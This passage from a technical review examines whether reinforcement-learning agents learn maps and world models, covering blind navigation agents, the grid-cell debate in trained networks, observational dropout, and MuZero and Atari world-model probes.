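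## Maps found in agents whose networks have no map-like layout

The Sokoban and chess networks in which researchers have found representations of future moves all keep a separate set of activations for each square of the board. A network whose memory is a plain list of numbers has no such place for a map, so the argument from architecture implies that a map is much less likely to form there. A network of this kind played Sokoban badly, but similar networks navigate well through places they can't see all at once. If an agent's memory holds a map of such a place, its network must have assembled the map over many steps.

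### A blind agent in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reward to train an agent to navigate virtual replicas of real houses without seeing them. In each episode, the agent started at a random place and received a goal such as "five metres north and two metres west of the start". It could step forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. The researchers trained it in 483 scenes and tested it in 18 others.

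The network is a three-layer LSTM whose memory is 3,072 numbers in no spatial order. It has no convolutions or map module. Wijmans and colleagues trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy, and gave it no side task.

At every step, a noise-free sensor gives the blind agent its position and heading relative to the start, and the goal is given in the same coordinates. A robot mapping a building normally has to work out both its own position and the layout around it. Here the sensor supplies the position, so the agent only has to learn where the walls and free space are.

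The reward also depends on the layout, because at each step the agent gains reward for shortening its walking distance to the goal, measured around the walls. This training signal is much more informative than a single reward on arrival, although the agent never receives the distance as an input and gets no reward during testing. Wijmans and colleagues describe their setup as having no inductive bias towards mapping, which is a fair description of the network but less so of the reward.

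They measured efficiency by SPL (success weighted by path length). A failed trip scores zero, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken.

| Navigator | Reached the goal (%) | SPL (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind agent | 95.1 | 62.9 |
| Clairvoyant Bug algorithm | 100 | 46.0 |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0 | 83.0 |

The Bug algorithm is a handwritten rule for an agent that heads straight for the goal and, when it meets a wall, follows the wall to the other side. In the clairvoyant version, the agent is also given the correct direction to turn, left or right. The blind agent follows walls too, but it takes shorter paths than the clairvoyant version.

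Without memory, the agent almost never reached the goal. When the researchers limited its memory to its most recent steps, its performance improved as they raised the limit to about a thousand steps, over which it travels 89 metres on average. The variety of houses used in training also mattered. An agent trained in a single scene with fixed coordinates learned the shortest paths there almost perfectly but failed every trip in a new scene.

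The agent has no sense of touch, but a linear probe on its memory detected with 98 per cent accuracy whether its last action had ended in a collision. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96 per cent. Collisions are easy to infer, because an agent that tried to step forward and hardly moved has probably hit something. This result is therefore weak evidence of a map, but a blind agent can only learn about walls by bumping into them, so it would need this information to build a map.

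### Transplanting the memory

To test what else the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a second agent of the same design, which they had trained separately to use such memories. The first agent made a trip, and the second then started from the same place with the same goal and the first agent's final memory.

The second agent's SPL was 85.0 per cent, 22 points above the first agent's, but not all of that gain came from the memory. Second agents scored 13 points less, or about 72 per cent, when they started with an empty memory or with one produced by a random-weight LSTM moved along the same path. Those 13 points are a fairer measure of the trained memory's contribution than the full 22. About three of the other nine points come from leaving out trips on which the first agent had failed. The second agent also started out facing the way the first had faced on arrival,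 which may have helped.

The memory was just as useful for the trip from the goal back to the start. A stored list of moves would be much less useful in that direction, so the result is evidence for some kind of spatial record.

The second agent gained mainly by cutting out detours. In a sample of 216 trips, 62 per cent of the first agent's paths contained at least one loop out and back, and the average loop took 101 steps. The second agent also crossed floor the first had not. On trips where the first agent had done worse than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first path, or 0.55 metres on the return trip. Distances of only a step or two suggest that it was cutting corners more than finding new corridors.

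Wijmans and colleagues also trained a version of the second agent with its position sensor switched off. It could often complete trips of up to five metres using the transplanted memory and its own record of moves. It needed a small transition model to predict how each action changed its position, but the researchers had trained it specifically for this test and added rewards to help it.

The transplant shows that the memory contains useful information about the house and that another network can learn to use it. But the second network may have learned to extract information that the original policy didn't use, so the transplant doesn't show how the first agent used its memory.

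### Drawing the map

A separate decoding network predicted a floor plan from the 3,072 numbers, marking each point of a 96 × 96 grid as free or blocked, but only within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent had been. The score was the area of overlap between the predicted and true plans, divided by the total area covered by either plan. The average score was 32.5 per cent with the trained agent's memory and 12.5 per cent for a random-weight LSTM.

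Some of what appears in the decoded maps comes from the decoder itself. When the agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's memory was necessary but not sufficient for these drawings.

The paper doesn't include a control in which a decoder is trained on the agent's complete list of positions. That list already amounts to a rough map, because everywhere the agent has walked is free space and everywhere it has bumped into something is probably a wall. An LSTM with random weights probably loses most of a long path soon after the agent walks it. The difference between 32.5 for the trained network and 12.5 for the random one therefore shows that training taught the network to retain this information for hundreds of steps. It doesn't show how much the network inferred beyond the path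 itself.

However, the memory is selective, unlike a simple recording. Other decoders estimated the agent's earlier positions from its memory. For positions 100 steps back, their average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given the memory from a different trip. The errors were larger for positions on detours. The agent seems to remember what helps it reach the goal and forget places that led nowhere, which would also explain why the second agent avoided those places.

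The blind agent's memory holds something like a map but shows little sign of a long plan. Predictions of where the agent would go were better than chance ten steps ahead but not at long range. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict a DRC's box moves 50 steps ahead, but a DRC sees the entire board, whereas the blind agent can't plan around a wall it hasn't yet met.

The same analysis of an agent with a depth camera gave mixed results. The random network did slightly better than the trained one on the overlap score (42.9 per cent against 40.1), but the trained network did better on a measure that gives equal weight to free and blocked space (61.8 against 53.1). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that maps emerge only when the agent has no easier solution. An agent with a camera may have one, since it can often see where it is going.

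Wijmans told Georgia Tech that the emergence of maps was surprising because the agent has to work out the structure of a place it has never seen. In their paper, he and his colleagues ask readers to "fight hindsight bias", but they also conclude that mapping may be a natural solution to navigation. Nayebi's theorem about memory supports that conclusion. For example, an agent might stand at the same point in two houses, with the same heading and goal, but have already found a wall in its way in one of them. Its current observation is the same in both houses but the best action is different, so it needs a different memory in each.

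Any agent that did this well would therefore be expected to keep some record of walls. It was less predictable that a general-purpose LSTM could learn from reward to keep one. The architecture can explain why an LSTM stores information for a long time, since its gates are designed to do that, but not why the information is about walls.

### Foraging with and without a position objective

Unlike the blind agent, the foraging agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* receive no position reading. Their world, ForageWorld, is a 96 × 96 grid with a new layout in every episode. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It eats cows from scattered herds, which shrink as it eats and recover slowly. It also has to drink, sleep and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half.

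The researchers trained the agent with PPO. Its memory is a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 512 numbers in no spatial order. In the standard version, the network also has to output its own position relative to the start, and training penalises the squared error of that estimate. This objective asks for part of a map. The researchers also trained agents without it, and the two versions differ sharply on one measure:

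| | With the position objective | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear decoding of past and future positions | Above chance up to 50–100 steps either way | At chance |
| Movement patterns | Exploratory loops, then direct trips to known food | Little changed |
| Performance | Better in large arenas | Worse in large arenas, similar in small ones |

The evidence about food patches comes from agents with the objective. They began each episode by looping out from the start and back, covering new directions each time, and later travelled directly between patches they had already found. A regression on 7,978 decisions by five agents about which patch to revisit showed that they favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and tended to avoid those where they had met predators.

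Agents without a recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner, so memory clearly matters. The regression is weaker evidence of what the memory contains. It explained only a modest part of the variation (pseudo-R² of 0.12), and none of its variables measured distance. A patch the agent visited recently is likely to be nearby, so the apparent preference for recent patches may partly be a preference for close ones.

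In a 2026 post about *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, the researchers call it surprising that the network encodes future positions 50 to 100 steps ahead, and a strong indicator of planning. As they point out, they never trained it to plan or to predict the environment, but they did train it to report its present position, and that alone might explain the result. The decoder predicts how far and in which direction the agent will have moved from where it is now. An agent near the right-hand edge of the arena will probably be further left 50 steps later, and was probably further left 50 steps earlier. A decoder given only the current position could therefore beat the researchers' baseline, which is the average distance travelled. It would also fall to chance if the network stopped encoding position, as happened when they removed the position objective. Comparing their decoder with one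 trained on the true current position would show how much more the network encodes about its route.

The researchers conclude that reward alone did not lead the network to encode the agent's position. Since the agents without the objective moved in much the same way as those with it, they may have encoded position in a form that a linear decoder misses, or found their way by other means, such as recognising terrain. The researchers could not test landmark use in detail because they had no record of exactly where the trees, rocks and lakes were.

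In both studies, the designers supplied the agent's position, as an input in the houses and as a training target in ForageWorld. Wijmans and colleagues cite earlier work by Jake Bruce and colleagues in which LSTMs did learn to locate themselves from navigation training, but in a single environment.

### Grid cells in networks that track position

The closest precedent for the dispute about Sokoban agents comes from neuroscience. Grid cells are nerve cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region of the mammalian brain. Each one fires whenever the animal is at any of a set of places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Most researchers think the cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements.

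In 2018 two groups reported grid-like units in artificial networks, but neither group's units arose from reward alone. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, used supervised learning to train networks to turn a series of movements into a position, a task called path integration. Some units responded in lattices, though often square ones. Andrea Banino and colleagues found roughly hexagonal patterns in a larger system that also included a navigation agent trained by reward. Dorrell and Whittington, in their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), call Banino's system a reinforcement learning model, but Wijmans and colleagues note that its grid units came from training directly for path integration.

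In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation of why such patterns appear. A natural reading of all this work was that path integration leads to grid cells in both neural networks and brains.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested that interpretation by training more than 11,000 networks, all with supervised learning. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to output its position. They varied the type of network, the training settings and the form of the output. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. Most networks learned to track position to within ten centimetres, but few had grid-like units.

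The form of the output made the difference:

| Form of the output | What the network had to produce | Grid-like units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cartesian | Two coordinates | No |
| Polar | A distance and an angle | No |
| Gaussian | Many units, each most active around its own place | No |
| Difference of Gaussians | The same, with a ring of negative values around each peak | Very rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes | A particular version of the previous form | Yes, with tuned settings |

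### How the output can determine the lattice

The ring of negative values matters because of the waves that make up the target. A difference of Gaussians subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one:

f(d) = A exp(−d²/2σ²) − B exp(−d²/2τ²)

Here d is the distance from the unit's preferred place, A and B are the heights of the bumps, and σ and τ are their widths. Any such shape is a sum of waves of different frequencies k. Suppose that σ is 1, τ is 2, and the two bumps have the same volume. Apart from a constant, the strength of each frequency is

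exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²)

This is 0 at k = 0, rises to a peak of 0.47 near k = 0.96, and then falls. The target therefore has one dominant wavelength, about 6.5 times the width of the narrow bump. A network that has to reproduce many such targets does best by encoding that wavelength. According to Sorscher and colleagues' theory, if activity can't fall below zero, the best pattern combines three waves at 60 degrees to each other, which makes a hexagonal lattice.

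If the bumps instead have the same height, the second term becomes 4 exp(−2k²). Ignoring its sign, the strength is then greatest at k = 0, where it is 3, and falls to zero near k = 0.96. A second peak near k = 1.36 reaches only 0.30. The slowest waves dominate the target, and nothing favours a lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several papers described targets with bumps of equal height, but the accompanying code used softmaxes, which give each bump the same total. When they trained networks on the targets as described, no grids appeared.

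They also searched densely among the differences of Gaussians that the theory favours. Only one of 1,086 runs outdid the networks trained on differences of softmaxes, and two repeats of that run with different random starting weights did not. When grids appeared, the width of the target set their spacing, so the model did not predict it. Almost every network also had only one grid spacing, whereas an animal has several groups of grid cells, called modules, each with its own spacing.

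Banino and colleagues used Gaussian targets and trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off. When Schaeffer and colleagues removed the dropout, they found no lattices with those targets. Sorscher and colleagues had already argued that the original patterns were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

### The reply and the state of the argument

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied that the critics' analysis and simulations had to be judged against their published theory. That theory, set out in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, predicts grid cells only in path-integrating networks whose activity can't be negative and whose targets have a central peak and a surrounding dip. A network that violates these conditions and has no grid cells doesn't contradict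 the theory. Some networks met the conditions and still had no grid cells, and those failures are harder to dismiss.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) argued in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that grid-like tuning almost never appears unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, also by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

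By January 2026 the debate had shifted to which combination of requirements produces grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington don't consider sensitivity to settings a fatal problem, because the brain could use the right ones. They are more concerned about the shape of the targets, because real place cells, which fire at particular locations, fit a plain Gaussian better than one with a surrounding dip.

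In these models, path integration aligns the units' hexagonal lattices. Networks that only have to encode position efficiently can develop hexagonal units, but their lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees. When the networks also have to integrate movement, the lattices line up, as they do within a module in animals. Alignment helps because when all the units in a module have the same pattern, shifted to different places, the active unit and the latest movement together determine which unit should be active next.

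Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the literature largely agrees on three requirements for grid cells: an accurate code for position that a nonlinear decoder can read, path integration, and biological limits such as low, nonnegative activity. They are participants in the debate, and the nonlinear objective comes from Dorrell's own earlier work. But Schaeffer and colleagues, who are among the critics, have since trained networks that develop multiple modules of grid cells by explicitly building in that objective and several other constraints.

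Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies that raise doubts about what the grid units do. In both, standard recurrent networks could still track position without their grid units, and relied mainly on other units that respond in parallel bands. The grid patterns were real, but by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's causal condition they were not a model that the networks used for path integration.

The DRC's path channels pass that test, because erasing them ruins the agent's play. But Taufeeque and colleagues compared only five DRCs, all of a single design, so the Sokoban work has nothing like the sample of 11,000 networks. A comparable study would train hundreds of Sokoban agents with different filter sizes, memory layouts and rewards, keep those that play well, and count how many contain path channels.

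## What agents learn when the design includes a place for a model

If architecture determined what a network learns, an agent with a separate component for modeling its world should reliably learn a good model. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) tested this by giving agents a component with the inputs and outputs of a transition model but never training it to predict. The paper draws on evolution, in which brains came to model the world because doing so helped animals survive, although nothing scored the brains' predictions.

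### Observational dropout

Their method, observational dropout, hides the environment from the agent for much of the time. The agent consists of two networks, a policy and a world model, and each time step has four stages:

1. The agent acts, and the real environment moves to its next state and pays out any reward.
2. With probability p, the "peek probability", the policy receives the real observation.
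3. Otherwise, the world model takes the policy's previous observation and the action, and outputs a new observation, which the policy receives instead.
4. The policy chooses its next action without any signal to tell it which kind of observation it has received.

At a peek probability of 5 per cent, the world model produces an average of 19 observations in a row, each from the one before. Errors accumulate until the next real observation.

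Training tries many slightly different versions of the weights of the world model and the policy, then moves the weights towards the versions that earned more reward. It never compares a generated observation with the real one. The world model improves only if its outputs help the policy earn reward.

A model can be inaccurate and still lead to a good policy, provided that it errs in the right direction. Freeman and colleagues give the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slightly tilted pole accelerates away from the vertical at 10 times its angle. The controller pushes back with k times the angle, plus some damping, and the pole stays up if k is greater than 10. Someone who believes that the pole accelerates at 20 times its angle will choose a k above 20, perhaps 25, which also keeps the real pole up. Someone who believes the figure is 5 might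 choose a k of 7, and the pole will fall.

### Cart-pole and car racing

Balancing a pole is too easy to require much of a model, so Freeman and colleagues used a harder version in which the agent first has to swing the pole up. The agent still succeeded when it saw only 10 per cent of real observations, and succeeded about half the time when it saw 5 per cent.

Freeman and colleagues tested what the world model had learned by training a new policy entirely inside it and then trying that policy on the real cart. The best models for this came from peek probabilities of about 3 to 5 per cent. With frequent real observations, the agent didn't need a model and never learned one. They report that the best model in the population gave a score of 593. A score above about 500 means that the agent swings the pole up and balances it most of the time. A model of the same size trained explicitly to predict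 gave 274, and one ten times as wide gave 430. They write that the advantage over explicit training disappears with the wider model, which doesn't fit these scores. However, 593 is the best result from a population while the other two scores are averages, so the comparison doesn't establish that training for reward alone usually produces a better model.

The learned models consistently represented balancing inaccurately. In one of them, the pole came to rest at a tilt, and a policy trained there could swing the real pole up but balance it only briefly. According to Freeman and colleagues, the original agent could keep a nearly upright pole in place with only an occasional real observation, so modeling balancing more accurately would have earned it little extra reward. The agent depended on the model during the swing, which took place mostly between real observations.

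In the car-racing task, the agent saw the track as a list of 16 numbers. These came from a network already trained to compress and reconstruct images, so the agent didn't have to learn from reward how to describe a scene. It drove well, with occasional errors, when it saw only 30 per cent of real observations. The model predicted small movements of the car relative to the road and some upcoming bends, but it also predicted a bend that wasn't there and tended to leave out the car's forward motion.

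They then trained a linear policy that received only the activations of the model's ten hidden units. Its average score was highest with models trained at a peek probability of about 40 per cent. The best policy scored 873, slightly below two published agents that scored 906 and 903. Learning to predict helps little when real observations are frequent, so models trained that way serve as a rough control. On average, their hidden units were less useful to the policy.

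### A partial model of a gridworld

The gridworld experiment is the most informative about architecture because Freeman and colleagues tried two different networks as the model. The agent moves around a 12 × 12 grid with 30 apples, which increase its reward, and 30 fires, which reduce it. It sees a 5 × 5 area around itself, and neither the policy nor the model has memory.

The transition rule in this world consists almost entirely of shifting the agent's view. When the agent moves right, everything it sees moves one square to the left, and a column of five new, mostly unpredictable squares appears on the right. After five moves in one direction, the view contains nothing from the last real observation, which may be why the best models here came from a peek probability of about 50 per cent rather than 3 to 5 per cent.

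The first network was fully connected and had 10,650 parameters. The second was a convolution with 1,201 parameters that computed each square's next contents from that square, its four direct neighbours and the action. Agents with the convolution earned more reward, though one reviewer of the paper saw no significant difference between the two. The models differed more clearly in what they learned. The convolutional ones learned recognisable shifts, while the fully connected ones learned transition maps that Freeman and colleagues call completely uninterpretable. The larger network could have come closer to the ideal predictor if they had trained it to predict, but training it for reward alone did not achieve this.

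Even the convolutional model was incomplete. A typical one reliably predicted the result of moving down or right, but not up or left. The architecture can't explain this gap, because its filter covers all four neighbours in the same way, so all four shifts are equally easy to represent. Predicting two directions was presumably enough, since an agent that can't see can favour the moves whose results it can predict.

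The design does cause one error. Many of the convolutional models failed to predict that an apple disappears when the agent eats it. A convolution applies the same rule at every square, so these models could not represent that the square under the agent was special.

### Whether the component has to predict

One reviewer objected that the component might not be a model at all (published reviews, NeurIPS, 2019). The reviewer pointed out that a sufficiently expressive policy could distinguish generated observations from real ones. The component could then pass the policy any useful code, even one that didn't resemble a future observation. Together, the two networks would amount to an ordinary recurrent network whose hidden state happened to have the dimensions of an observation.

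Freeman and colleagues accept this in the published paper and describe the limiting case as "a strange sort of recurrent network". They respond that they usually kept the policies too small for it to happen. A small policy has to treat real and generated observations in much the same way, so a generated observation is useful only if it resembles a real one in the ways that affect the next action. They give their own fully connected gridworld models as a counterexample, since policies did almost as well with those as with the convolutional ones.

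The sizes of the policies support this answer up to a point. Based on the layer sizes in the paper's appendix, the cart-pole policy has 71 parameters and the gridworld policy has about 8,500. The larger policy had more room to learn a private code, and it seems to have learned something like one when paired with a fully connected model. But the same policy paired with a convolutional model led to partial prediction, so policy size wasn't the only influence.

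This complicates calling the model emergent. Prediction is absent from the training objective, and nobody can recover the next observation from the action that the policy outputs, so the model passes Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's test for emergence. A stricter sense of the word also excludes what the architecture supplies, which here was a great deal. The architecture fixed the model's inputs as an observation and an action, required its output to have the format of an observation, and mixed that output with real observations before passing them to a policy too simple to handle two encodings. Reward determined which transitions the model learned and how accurately. The content can fairly be called emergent, but the designers had already made something like prediction the easiest way to earn reward.

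A DRC has none of this machinery, so the shifts that Taufeeque and colleagues found in its weights are less a product of deliberate design than those in the gridworld models. Both kinds of shift still depend on small filters that work the same way at every square.

Another reviewer questioned how general such a model could be. People usually want a world model because it should help with new tasks, such as driving the same track backwards, and a model trained only to support one task might not help with others. Freeman and colleagues didn't test this.

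### What MuZero's model can predict

MuZero trains its model more directly, to predict rewards, values and policies. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether this model is good enough for finding better policies. They trained 80 agents across Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the discounted sum of the rewards the model predicted with the true discounted sum.

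The error was close to zero for short stretches of an agent's own play. It grew with the number of steps, even within the 5 or 10 steps for which the model was unrolled in training. When He and colleagues tested every possible sequence of four or eight actions, the error was larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents later learned.

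Errors in a learned model limit what search can achieve, because search can't find a good policy if the model mispredicts that policy's results. Jinke He and colleagues tested MuZero's search without the learned action preferences that normally guide it, and replaced its value estimates with simulated play, so that success depended on the model. Search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the learned preferences, search improved on them in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The preferences seem to keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is accurate.

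He and colleagues speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a more powerful way to represent policies and values, much as extra computation helps the DRC in what Guez and colleagues called "model-free planning". If so, the two agents differ less than their designs suggest. MuZero may use its transition model partly as additional depth, and the DRC, which has no such component, uses some of its depth to represent transitions.

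Later work suggests that MuZero can tolerate some of these errors. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained versions with a decoder that turned the hidden state back into a picture of the game. In 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku, the pictures stayed mostly accurate over long simulations. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, they stayed close to the true game for about five steps, the number used in training. The Gomoku search also explored impossible positions, such as a stone on an occupied point or play after a win. Yet the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game, and averaging many estimates cancelled some of the errors.

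Performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the network, which gave the network additional training to preserve the picture in its hidden state, so an ordinary MuZero may preserve less. The decoder made little overall difference to how well the agents played, which suggests that they didn't need an accurate picture.

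### Models trained to predict the next frame

A stronger objective still doesn't guarantee a good model. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined five agents whose models learn to predict what comes next on the screen. They froze each finished model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it, and tried that policy in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. Freeman and colleagues had used the same test on the cart-pole.

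| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained inside the frozen model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern extends beyond Pong. Lu and colleagues tested four agents on a standard set of 26 Atari games, and for each agent the new policies did worse in at least 22 games.

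Balls vanished or changed direction for no reason when an outside policy played inside the frozen models, but the simulated games looked consistent when the agents' own policies played. Each model had kept learning from one policy's latest games, so it may have needed to be accurate only in situations close to those games. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training while the policies went on learning. Two agents got clearly worse and a third got slightly worse, but Simulus did not, so the explanation is at best partial.

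The training objective can also give too little weight to details that matter for the task. In Pong, the ball covers only a few pixels, so a model can omit it and still predict most of the picture correctly. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the area around the ball. Policies trained inside the resulting models scored 5.8 to 12.0 points higher for four of the five designs, though all remained far from the maximum score of 21.

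### What probes find in these models

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that predict Atari frames. In IRIS, a tokenizer compresses each frame into 16 symbols, and a transformer predicts the symbols to come. Zhang scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

In Breakout, a linear probe on the tokenizer predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83. The best layer of the transformer, the part of IRIS built to model the game, reached 0.85, only 0.02 higher. Probes for the paddle's position and the score exceeded 0.99, but probes on the raw pixels, the input control, did as well, so those two results are not evidence of learning.

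The transformer may have learned more than the small gain for the ball indicates. The tokenizer processes one frame at a time, and a single frame shows the ball's position but not its speed or direction. Zhang suggests that the tokenizer handles space and the transformer handles change over time, which a probe for position in a single frame can't assess.

Zhang's controls are hard to interpret. For the ball's horizontal position, probes scored −1.31 on raw pixels and −1.21 on a model with random weights. But the random model scored −1.14 even for the paddle, whose position probes can read almost perfectly from raw pixels. That is below the −0.53 from shuffled labels. Scores so far below zero suggest that those probes overfitted. If so, they are a poor measure of what the architecture provides before training.

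Zhang also moved the transformer's activations along the probes' directions, and larger shifts changed its predictions more. A large enough shift in almost any direction might do that, and Zhang doesn't describe a comparison with random directions. Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

A probe can read the present state very accurately even when the model predicts transitions poorly. In Pong, Zhang's linear probe on DIAMOND predicted the ball's position with an R² of 0.98, yet a new policy that Lu and colleagues trained inside their own copy of DIAMOND lost badly in the real game. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately created this mismatch in a cart-pole simulation by leaving the state perfectly readable and adding noise only to the transitions. The probes stayed at an R² of 1 while the reward fell.

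In trained models, velocities were harder to decode than positions, particularly when the models had learned from images. The error for velocity was 3 to 22 per cent of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for position in most cases. An image shows position directly, but a model has to infer velocity from several images and needs it to predict the next one.

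### How far a slot predicts its contents

When an agent's design includes a place for a model, researchers know where to look and what form the contents are likely to take. They can infer little from the design about the model's accuracy, which depends more on what the training rewards and which situations the agent meets. If they knew only that an agent contained a frame predictor, they could reasonably expect to find the ball's position in it, but they should be much less confident that another agent could learn to play inside it.

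This counts against the simplest argument from architecture. A component built to map a state and an action to a next state pushes training towards a transition model much more strongly than anything in a DRC does. If even such a component often learns a model that is accurate only near the agent's usual behaviour, a DRC's ability to represent Sokoban's rules is little reason to expect it to learn a complete model of them.

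The gridworld result supports a narrower version of the argument. Both networks had the same place in the agent, the same reward and the same policy design, but only the one with shared local filters learned a recognisable shift, and it had about a ninth as many parameters as the other. Local filters therefore predicted the form of the learned rule better than the presence of a place for a model did. This makes the directional kernels in a DRC less surprising. The gridworld model was missing some directions, which is a reason to expect such kernels to cover only the moves the agent needs.
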